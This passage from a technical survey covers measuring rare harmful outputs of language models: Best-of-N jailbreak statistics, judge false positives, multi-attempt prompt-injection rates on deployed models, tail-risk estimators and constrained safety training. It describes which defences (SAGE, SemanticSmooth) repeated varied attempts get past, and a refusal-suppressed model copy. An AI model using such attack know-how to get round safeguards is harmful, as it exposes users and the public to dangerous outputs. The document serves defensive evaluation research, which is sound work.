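Best-of-N jailbreaking usually changes the prompt and draws a new response at the same time. Hughes and colleagues separated the two effects by resampling prompts that had already worked. At temperature 1, those prompts produced a harmful response again only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model, so most successes depended partly on chance. The attack still worked at temperature 0, which removes most of that randomness, because new wordings supplied enough variety by themselves. Success after 10,000 variations fell by only 0.7 percentage points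 on Claude 3 Opus, and by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Biroli's grid compares the benefit of sampling another response to the same variation with that of trying a new variation. At first, another response helps the attacker almost as much as a new variation, because each is another attempt with a small probability $p$ of success. Extra responses help less once the attacker has sampled the most favourable variations several times. In his fits, this happens at around 2 responses per variation for Llama 3.1 8B, 6 to 9 for the Qwen models and 15 for Gemma 2 9B.

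Much of a variation's effect is already present in the model's internal state before it starts responding. Biroli trained a linear predictor on this state after the model had read the varied prompt. For requests outside its training data, the predictor explained 69% of the differences in harm probability between variations of the same request. Variations that make harm more likely therefore do so for a reason that persists across repeated samples.

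### Attempts that do not differ

A best-of-N figure means little if the attempts are copies of one another, which can easily happen. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in their own work. One of their attacks rewrote each request in a fixed, disguised form, so its 100 prompts for a request were identical, and the model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The model generated each of the 100 stored responses separately, but they amounted to one attempt with tiny numerical differences. The team switched to temperature 1 and reran everything.

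As a check, they recommend dividing the number of distinct responses per request by the number of attempts. In their main results, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low ratio doesn't always mean an error, since a filter that blocks every attempt returns the same refusal each time.

With the attempts fixed, the team tested which source of variety each defence was vulnerable to, using Llama 3.1 8B and 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. A separate classifier that screened prompts let 13 disguised requests succeed when the wording stayed the same and 57 when it changed between attempts. SAGE, in which the model judges the request in the same response that answers it, let 67 succeed with fixed wording and 74 with changing wording, a difference that chance could explain.

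SAGE failed mostly because of randomness in sampling. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the number of disguised requests that got past it from 59 to 16 on Llama 3.1 8B, from 17 to 1 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 12 to 0 on Gemma 2 9B. Without a defence, the same change reduced successes only from 96 to 83, from 98 to 86 and from 97 to 74 on the same three models, respectively.

The same team also tested SemanticSmooth, a defence that paraphrases the prompt several times and takes a vote. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the per-attempt success of disguised requests from 50% to 33%, but the share of requests with at least one success in 100 attempts fell by only two percentage points. The real benefit may be even smaller, because the team accidentally let the defence's internal judge see the undisguised request. Under an expected-cost constraint, cutting the average harm rate by a third would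 look like good progress, but here it gave little protection against an attacker who could try 100 times.

The per-attempt figures also confirm that requests differ in difficulty. On undefended Gemma 2 9B, attacks that randomly varied characters succeeded on 4.28% of attempts. If every request had that same probability, 99% of requests would succeed within 100 attempts, but 62% did.

### How a judge's errors accumulate

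A judge gets as many chances to make a mistake as the attacker gets to succeed. If it wrongly flags a harmless response with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

With a false-positive rate of $f=0.1\%$ and $N=1{,}000$ harmless responses, the probability of at least one false success is $1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% error rate, which produces a false success for 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts. To keep false successes below 1% of requests over 10,000 attempts, a judge could wrongly flag only about one harmless response in a million. No realistic validation set is large enough to confirm such a rate.

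This problem is worse when harmful responses are rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Slightly more than half of the responses it flags are then harmless, even though it classifies about 99.9% of all responses correctly.

Biroli had people label 500 responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the responses flagged by Granite Guardian were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench classifier and 88% of those flagged by both. The errors varied by request. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 responses flagged by Granite Guardian alone were harmful, and its false flags made up about 1.4% of all responses. At that rate, 100 attempts would produce a false success for about three quarters of those requests. With Granite Guardian as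 the only judge, all 400 requests succeeded within 10,000 attempts, but 39 never succeeded when Biroli required both judges to agree.

The judges also missed some harmful responses. The human reviewers found 3 among 96 responses that both judges had passed. That sample is tiny, but both judges passed 3.8 million responses in total. If even 1% of those were harmful, the judges missed about 38,000 harmful responses, more than the roughly 29,000 that at least one judge correctly flagged, as estimated from the audit.

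Hughes and colleagues read every flagged response, which removed false successes but could still undercount real ones. Their attack stopped when the automated judge reported a success. If a person later overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure, even though further attempts might have succeeded. They attribute the apparent levelling off of success on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this.

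Zhang and colleagues also graded the severity of the successful responses in their test of SAGE on Llama 3.1 8B. Of the 67 requests that succeeded at least once, only 24 produced operationally useful specifics. For harms where one working answer is enough, 24 is more relevant than 67.

### Deployed models in 2026

Some developers now publish attack success rates by number of attempts, though mainly for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. The harm is that the model follows those instructions, so these figures don't measure how often a user can obtain a forbidden answer. They do show how the chance of a successful attack grows with repeated attempts on current systems.

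In July 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's capabilities and safety tests, for Claude Opus 5. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. The figure was 5.9% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark (the most robust model from another developer), and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fifteen attempts against Opus 5 therefore succeeded less often than a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded 3.1% of the time.

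The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Anthropic's November 2025 model on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Success rates also depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that attacks in a restricted coding environment never succeeded, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Additional safeguards lowered the rate for 200 attempts to 57.1%.

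The next table compares these measurements with what would happen if every test scenario had the same $p$ and attempts were independent.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Success if $p$ were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no additional safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | practically 100% |

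Every measured value is lower than the equal-$p$ formula predicts, so the formula overstates the risk from a persistent attacker. The gap could be because some scenarios are much harder than others, or because successive attempts resemble each other. The single-attempt figure still badly understates the risk.

Outsiders can make such comparisons only when a developer publishes results for more than one number of attempts. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave results for several numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for prompt injection, Google published no prompt injection test, and Meta's results didn't show how success grew with repeated attempts.

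*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted successes by step for jailbreak attacks that revise the prompt after each refusal. With one such method, 247 of 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, as did 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. Successes had dropped sharply by the third step. The strongest attack on Fable 5.1 did not revise the prompt, so limiting repeated attempts would do little to stop it.

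## Estimating the probability of rare severe outputs

Repeated sampling measures a model's harm rate well only if some harmful responses turn up during the test. Suppose a developer samples $n$ independent responses and all of them are harmless. If each response had a probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance of this result was $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give a clean test 5% of the time satisfies

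$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A clean test therefore supports only an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the harm rate, at 95% confidence. For 1,000 responses, the bound is 0.3%. If users then make a million attempts, a harm rate of 0.3% would give them about 3,000 harmful responses. The true rate may be far lower, but a clean test of this size is likely under a huge range of rates:

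| True harm rate | Chance that 1,000 responses are all harmless | Expected harmful responses in a million | Chance of at least one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 3,000 | practically 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 | practically 100% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 0.01 | 1% |

To show directly that a million attempts have at most a 1% chance of producing any harm, a developer would need about 300 million clean samples. The judge would also have to detect every harmful response. If it detects only half of them, the upper bound on the probability of harm per attempt doubles from $3/n$ to $6/n$, where $n$ is the number of clean samples.

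The bound applies only to the distribution the developer sampled from. Sampling one response to each of a thousand prompts bounds the average harm rate over the prompt distribution, while sampling a thousand responses to one prompt bounds the harm rate for that prompt only. An expected-cost constraint limits the first kind of quantity, an average over prompts.

### Rare prompts and rare responses

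Harm can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because ordinary prompts cause it only occasionally. If the concentrated and even models from earlier both have an average harm rate of one in 10,000, the concentrated model always responds harmfully to one prompt in 10,000, while the even model responds harmfully to every prompt one time in 10,000. Both have the same average cost, and both would produce no harmful responses in a test of 1,000 prompts, with one response each, about 90% of the time. Sampling more responses to the same prompts would eventually expose the even model, but would expose the concentrated model only if the test included one of its dangerous prompts.

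In real models, many prompts produce harm only occasionally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They compared one greedy response per request with 10,000 responses sampled at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
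|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these may be judge errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one in every 7,400 harmless responses could produce the entire 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. The much lower figure for Olmo 3 7B suggests that the judge is usually more accurate than that, although its error rate could differ between models.

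### Importance sampling for one prompt

Sampling 10,000 responses to every prompt takes a lot of compute and still can't measure a probability of one in a million. Angell and colleagues therefore sample from a deliberately less safe copy of the model and correct for the difference between the copy and the original.

Let $\pi(y|x)$ be the probability that the original model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q(y|x)$ the probability that the copy does. Let $h(x,y)$ be 1 if the judge labels the response harmful and 0 otherwise. The harm probability of the prompt is

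$$p(x) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,h(x,y) = \sum_y q(y|x)\,\frac{\pi(y|x)}{q(y|x)}\,h(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{q(y|x)}\,h(x,y)\right].$$

So a developer can sample from the copy, give each harmful response the weight $\pi/q$ and each harmless response the weight 0, and average the weights. This is *importance sampling*, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events.

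Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the copy gives it with probability 0.5. The answer's weight is $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. In 500 samples from the copy, the answer appears about 250 times, and the estimate is $250 \times 0.0002/500 = 0.0001$, with a standard error of about 4.5% of its value. In 500 samples from the original, there is a 95% chance that the answer never appears. Matching the precision of importance sampling would take about five million samples from the original.

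The real gain is much smaller because there are many harmful answers and their weights vary. If the copy differs too much from the original, a few responses carry nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes unstable. The researchers made the copy by partly suppressing an internal activation pattern associated with refusal. To keep it close to the original, they could blend the two models' token probabilities and return to the original model after the opening tokens. They chose the settings on a tenth of the requests and used the same copy for all of them. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples.

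This evidence is weakest for the rarest harms. The reference values came from 10,000 direct samples, and a single harmful response in 10,000 is compatible with any true probability from about 0.0000025 to 0.00056. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harm, so it could not reveal false alarms on them. One published estimate, $5\times10^{-12}$, is too small to check by direct sampling.

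Importance sampling is correct on average, but a single run can miss a kind of harmful response that the copy rarely gives. Suppose the original gives such a response with probability $10^{-4}$ and the copy with probability $10^{-7}$. The response would almost certainly not appear in 500 samples from the copy, so the estimate would omit it. If it did appear, its weight of 1,000 would raise the estimate to at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. Blending in the original's token probabilities reduces this problem by limiting how much less likely the copy can make each token, but the remaining differences multiply across tokens. With an equal blend over the first 20 tokens, a response could still be about a million times less likely under the copy than under the original.

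The method measures rare responses to prompts that the developer already has. It doesn't find rare prompts, and it requires access to the model's weights.

### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

Once a developer has harm probabilities for a sample of prompts, the next step is to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. If a share $F(\tau)$ of prompts have a harm probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

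$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of a set of reworded requests and predicted the worst case in the other 70% well. But if no test prompt exceeds $\tau$, the estimated $F(\tau)$ is 1, and the formula gives a risk of zero for any $n$. Predicting something worse than anything in the test requires assuming a shape for the tail.

Jones and colleagues take that assumption from extreme-value theory, which studies the largest values in large samples. Their procedure has four steps:

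1. Estimate the harm probability $p_i$ of each prompt in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$, which rises with $p_i$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$ and convert the score back to a probability.

If $Q(n)$ is the harm probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the line implies

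$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k},$$

where $c$ and $k$ are fitted constants. The form is the same as in the power law of Hughes and colleagues, but here it describes the most dangerous prompts instead of the share of requests that succeed.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a harm probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a harm probability above one in 10,000. $-\log Q$ then falls by a third as the number of prompts grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will have a harm probability above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will be above 1.7%. An evaluator could therefore use a test set of 1,000 prompts with almost no visible failures to predict that about one prompt in 100,000 produces harmful output at least once in 60 attempts on average.

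Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions, whatever distribution the values come from. The straight line in step 3 corresponds to one of these, the Gumbel family. The researchers chose it partly by analogy with the power laws that describe how language models improve during training, and did not derive it from how models produce harmful text. They also assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores are already in the tail.

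The main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. The team used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict how risky the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. To avoid sampling, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. This takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

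The extreme-value forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The extreme-value method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

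In a smaller test, closer to what a user would see, the team sampled 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. When the highest probability rose from below 50% in the test set to above 50% in the larger set, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three quarters of the time. The error may be smaller partly because the probabilities were higher, since 0.2 and 0.4 differ by much less on a logarithmic scale than $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ do.

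The method can describe both kinds of rarity. The extended line predicts how many prompts have a harm probability above a chosen level. Combining all the prompts' probabilities gives the aggregate risk, which in the experiments could be high even when no single prompt had a high harm probability.

### Fitting a Beta distribution to success rates

Forecasting is a different problem when an attacker keeps trying to get an answer to one request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* uses a method called SABER to predict ASR@N, the attack success rate within N attempts, from fewer attempts.

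The simplest approach would be to estimate $p$ for each request by dividing successes by attempts, then put the estimate into $1-(1-p)^N$. This would predict a success rate of zero for every $N$ if a request had no successes in 100 attempts, even though a request with a true $p$ of 0.5% fails all 100 attempts 61% of the time.

SABER instead assumes that the values of $p$ follow a Beta($\alpha,\beta$) distribution across requests, and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed success counts most likely. A request with no successes then counts as evidence of a small $p$, which may still be above zero. For large $N$, the exact Beta formula for ASR@N simplifies to

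$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The share of requests without a success is therefore proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. Comparing the formula at $N$ with the same formula at a measured number of attempts $n$ removes the constant:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N \approx (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If ASR@100 is 80% and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast for ASR@1,000 is $1-0.2\times 0.1^{0.4}$, or about 92%. Raising ASR from 80% to 95% would take about 32 times as many attempts at $\alpha=0.4$, but only about 6 times as many at $\alpha=0.8$. A smaller $\alpha$ therefore means that ASR grows more slowly with repeated attempts, although one passage in the paper has this relationship reversed.

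The SABER evaluation covered three kinds of attack on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, with two automated judges. It used 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests to measure the true ASR@1,000, and 100 attempts per request to predict it. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, versus 12.04 for the simple approach. SABER's largest error was on randomly altered prompts against GPT-4.1-mini, where it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

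The Beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in 9 of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. A poor fit didn't always hurt the forecast, but the forecasts extrapolated only tenfold, from 100 attempts to 1,000. If the exponent keeps rising with $N$, as Biroli found, a forecast with a fixed $\alpha$ will be too low at larger budgets. The paper reports that SABER already underestimated more often than it overestimated.

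Each attempt in these experiments used a new attack prompt and a new response. The Beta fit therefore measures how hard requests are under a given attack, but it can't show whether success depends on a rare prompt or a rare response. For example, a request with a $p$ of 1% might have one wording in 100 that always works, or 100 wordings that each work 1% of the time.

### Sampling rare prompts without the model's weights

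An outside evaluator often has access only to a model's responses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduced RareTrap, a method for this setting that estimates how often prompts from a fixed distribution produce extreme behaviour.

The prompt distribution comes from a separate, usually small language model, the *surrogate*. A fixed mapping converts a list of 200 random numbers into 40 of the surrogate's tokens, which form the prompt. The evaluator sends 1,000 such prompts to the target model, scores the responses and keeps the most extreme tenth, which sets a score threshold. The evaluator then makes small random changes to the numbers behind those 100 prompts to produce new prompts. The procedure accepts a change only if the response stays above the threshold, and it also favours numbers that were likely under the original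 distribution. After 900 new queries, the evaluator again has 1,000 prompts, all with responses above the threshold, and repeats the process with a higher one.

Each completed round multiplies the probability by 0.1. In one run on Qwen3-14B, three rounds led to a set in which 41% of prompts reached the final threshold. The estimate was therefore

$$0.1^3 \times 0.41 = 0.00041,$$

from 3,700 queries. Sampling 3,700 prompts directly would produce only one or two such cases on average.

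The experiments measured two behaviours that waste computing resources, responses of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition, but not harmful content. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimated probability of an overlong response from the ten open-weight models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. For the two commercial models, it was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four of their settings, and the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the direct estimate's 95% interval each time. They caution that they haven't validated much smaller probabilities.

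The team used greedy decoding for the open-weight models, so each prompt had one fixed response and the method measured only rare prompts. For the two commercial models, they used the providers' default sampling, which mixes rare prompts with rare responses.

Applying the method to harmful content would need a score that rises gradually before a response becomes harmful. Response length rises gradually, but a judge's binary label of "harmful" or "harmless" does not. A cost model's score might work if some refusals score closer to the boundary than others. If nearly all refusals get the same score, the procedure can't distinguish prompts that are closer to causing harm. Ties were a problem even with response length. In one run on Qwen3-14B, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two rounds, and no probability was reported after six levels.

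### Equal average cost, different results

The table shows what each method would add to a measurement of average cost for the concentrated and even models, which both have an average harm rate of one in 10,000. It assumes that the judge is accurate and that the score RareTrap uses rises gradually toward harm.

| Method and test | Even model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, 1,000 prompts | Finds a harm probability near 0.01% for every prompt | Finds no harm 90% of the time, because the test contains no dangerous prompt |
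| Extreme-value forecast, 1,000 prompts with known probabilities | Predicts a worst prompt near 0.01%, and a 63% chance of harm over 10,000 prompts | Has nothing to fit 90% of the time, because every measured probability is zero |
| Beta fit, 159 requests with 100 attempts each | Sees one or two successes on average, too few for a reliable $\alpha$ | Sees no success 98% of the time |
| RareTrap with greedy decoding | Probably finds nothing, because the most likely response to each prompt is harmless | Could find the dangerous prompts in roughly 4,000 queries |

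No single method would reliably tell the two models apart. Importance sampling would identify the even model, but for the concentrated model it would usually return zero everywhere, as it would for a perfectly safe model. The Beta fit needs at least a few successes. If every success count is zero, the likelihood keeps increasing as the distribution shrinks toward $p=0$, so there is no best fit from which to forecast.

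Combining importance sampling with a black-box search over prompts would cover both kinds of rarity better, but it would still miss prompts that are both rare and only occasionally harmful. If one prompt in 10,000 produces harm one time in 10,000, the average rate is one in 100 million, and neither method alone is designed to find such prompts.

### Changed prompts and unseen failures

Every forecast depends on the prompts used to make it. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to make the wording adversarial. Some rewordings changed the estimated harm probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5 7B, the estimate rose from zero to 14%. For 100 requests, they checked this by sampling 100 responses each to the original and the most dangerous rewording. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with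 a harmful response rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the rewording.

The team successfully predicted the worst case on unseen prompts, but that only partly addresses this problem. They split the prompts at random, so nearly every request would have had rewordings in both parts. The predictions covered new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting for new requests.

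The other methods have the same weakness. In the SABER experiments, the fitted $\alpha$ for GPT-4.1-mini ranged from 0.16 to 0.99 across the three attacks, even though the requests and judge were the same. A forecast based on one attack would therefore be badly wrong about how quickly another succeeds. For RareTrap, changing the surrogate lowered the probability of an overlong response from Nemotron Nano 9B from 54.5% to 0.93%. Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues did not test any change in the prompt distribution, and they note that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

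A forecast can miss a rare type of failure even when the distribution of prompts stays the same. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that always produces harm, while the harm probabilities of all other prompts follow a smooth curve. A test of 1,000 prompts misses the phrase 98% of the time. The ten highest scores then fit the smooth curve well but contain no information about the phrase, yet 100,000 prompts from the same distribution have an 86% chance of including it at least once. A good fit to the observed tail is therefore weak evidence against a separate, rarer cause of harm.

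RareTrap could miss the phrase too, since it explores by making small changes to prompts that already produce extreme responses. If prompts near the phrase produce responses no worse than any others, nothing guides the search toward it. A developer who suspects a particular failure can search for it directly, but finding a prompt that triggers the failure doesn't show how often users would encounter it.

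### Probability without severity

The probability of harm measures how often a model's responses are harmful, but not how much damage they do. Suppose 1% of one model's responses have a cost of 1, one in 100,000 of a second model's responses have a cost of 1,000, and all other responses have a cost of 0. Both models have an average cost of 0.01, but the second would seem 1,000 times safer if we compared only their probabilities of harm.

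None of the judges in these experiments measured damage. Angell and colleagues used a five-score judge and counted anything at or above 0.75 as harmful. Those scores reflect how much a response helps with the request, so a complete answer to a minor request can score higher than a partial answer to a catastrophic one. Jones and colleagues looked for particular sentences and keywords. The SABER team used yes-or-no judges and suggested extending the method to several severity levels.

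Importance sampling could estimate expected damage if a developer replaced $h(x,y)$ with a damage score $D(x,y)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[D(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{q(y|x)}\,D(x,y)\right].$$

The copy would then have to produce the most damaging responses often enough to measure them, but it might produce mostly minor ones. The developer would also need a reliable damage score. The severity classifier that Ji and colleagues trained recognised only 64% of severe cases. Unless false alarms offset the missed cases, such a classifier would understate the rate of severe responses by about a third, however many samples the developer took.

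## Training experiments that replace the average

If harmful responses get through because training averages their costs, then combining the costs differently, with the same data and cost model, should leave fewer of them. The CS-RLHF experiments couldn't test this because all four of their models constrained an average. Other teams have constrained different quantities, and their results mostly agree with the prediction, but few of their comparisons change only the constrained quantity.

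### Counting only the harmful side of the cost

Safety compensation works because safe responses have negative costs. A method called RePO (rectified policy optimization) treats every negative cost as zero. Peng and colleagues write the positive part of the cost as $C^+ = \max\{C, 0\}$ and penalise its average:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; -\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[C^+(x,y)\right].$$

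The average of $C^+$ is zero only if no response has a positive cost. If a model gives any response with a positive cost, the last term grows without limit as $\lambda$ grows, so that model cannot be the minimum. The solution is therefore the same as for the strict problem that Dai and colleagues first stated and then dropped, which constrains every response.

A real language model gives every response some probability, so its average positive cost never quite reaches zero and $\lambda$ would rise forever. RePO caps $\lambda$, which turns the strict condition back into a heavy penalty.

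In each training step, the model responds to a batch of prompts and the cost model sorts the responses into safe and unsafe. Safe responses affect the update only through their reward. For unsafe responses, the update combines reward and cost with weights of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Then $\lambda$ rises by a small multiple of the batch's average positive cost and never falls.

Suppose a batch of 128 contains 30 responses with a cost of 4 and 98 with a cost of $-8$. The average cost is about $-5.2$, so with a limit of 0, Safe RLHF would reduce $\lambda$. RePO counts negative costs as 0, which makes the average $120/128 \approx 0.94$, so it raises $\lambda$ by about 0.09 at its Alpaca-7B learning rate of 0.1. About 150 such batches would take $\lambda$ from its starting value of 1 to the cap of 15.

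Much of RePO's advantage probably comes from this one-way movement. In the earlier exact solution, replacing $C$ with $C^+$ shrinks the cost difference between a harmful answer at 3 and a refusal at $-3$ from 6 to 3. With $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=1$, training would multiply the odds of harm for request A by $e^{1-3}\approx 0.14$, compared with 0.0067 under Safe RLHF. So at the same $\lambda$, RePO suppresses the harmful answer less than Safe RLHF does. It becomes stricter because $\lambda$ keeps rising as long as any sampled response is unsafe.

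Peng and colleagues compared the two methods on two starting models. They used the cost model to evaluate responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, and GPT-4o to evaluate responses to roughly 500 prompts, four fifths of which came from other safety datasets.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Unsafe (cost model) | Unsafe (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | $-12.50$ | 9.4% | 48.8% |
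| Alpaca-7B | RePO | $-13.85$ | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | $-6.92$ | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | $-12.43$ | 8.5% | 31.4% |

RePO cut the share of unsafe responses by more than half according to the cost model, and by about 40% according to GPT-4o. The two judges' unsafe rates differ mostly because the prompts differed. When training started from Alpaca-7B, GPT-4o judged 6% of the RePO model's responses unsafe on the 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts it shared with the cost model, close to the cost model's 3.9%. On prompts about physical safety, GPT-4o judged 51% unsafe. Removing compensation doesn't help much with harms that the training prompts or the cost model cover poorly.

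This comparison is a weak test of the causal claim, because RePO lowered the average cost too. Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B and RePO on Llama 3.2 3B ended with almost the same average cost, $-12.50$ and $-12.43$, and with similar unsafe shares, 9.4% and 8.5%. The starting models differ, so this doesn't show that the shape of the penalty is irrelevant, but part of RePO's advantage may come from stronger training against cost.

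The training settings differed as well. For Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF model was the released Beaver-v1, which Dai and colleagues had trained. For Llama 3.2 3B, the team trained both models itself, but RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's, and its settings scaled the reward down to one-twentieth.

The training logs are better evidence. The team trained Alpaca-7B with both methods on three sets of prompts, chosen so that its average cost started above, near or below the limit, using five random seeds. Near the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO. Where the average met the limit from the start, Safe RLHF gave the model little training signal to change its unsafe responses, whereas RePO still gave it one.

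RePO still penalises an average, but $C^+$ is a better quantity to average because it is never negative. By Markov's inequality, a low average limits the fraction of responses that can have a high cost. Training can still miss a severe response that is too rare to appear in its samples.

### Comparing whole cost distributions

RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), by Chittepu and colleagues, constrains the whole distribution of costs through its *quantiles*. The 90% quantile, for instance, is the cost that 90% of responses don't exceed. $Q_\theta(q)$ denotes the quantile at share $q$ for the model in training, and $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ denotes the same quantile for the reference model.

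The trained model has the safer distribution in the sense of *first-order stochastic dominance* if $Q_\theta(q) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ for every $q$. Equivalently, for any threshold, its chance of exceeding that threshold is no higher than the reference model's. This is a demanding comparison, and for many pairs of distributions neither side wins at every quantile. RAD therefore adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a target $\kappa$:

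$$G = \int_0^1 \big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q)\big)_+\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where $(z)_+ = \max\{z,0\}$. The quantiles that got worse add up to a second quantity, the *reverse violation*:

$$V = \int_0^1 \big(Q_\theta(q) - Q_{\text{ref}}(q)\big)_+\, dq.$$

The average cost falls by exactly $G - V$. The constraint limits only $G$, which allows a new form of compensation, where lower costs on some responses make up for higher costs on others. Suppose 90% of the reference model's responses cost 0 and the worst 10% cost 5. After training, 90% cost $-12$ and the worst 10% cost 8. Then $G = 0.9 \times 12 = 10.8$, which meets the team's target of 10 even though the worst responses have become worse.

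To put more emphasis on bad outcomes, RAD can multiply each quantile's contribution by a weight $w(q)$. Each choice of weights corresponds to a summary of the cost distribution,

$$\rho_w = \int_0^1 w(q)\,Q(q)\,dq.$$

Equal weights give the ordinary average. A weight of 10 on the worst tenth of responses and 0 on the rest gives the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at the 90% level, which is the average cost of that tenth. In the example above, the CVaR rises from 5 to 8 and the weighted $G$ is zero, so the model would violate the CVaR version of the constraint.

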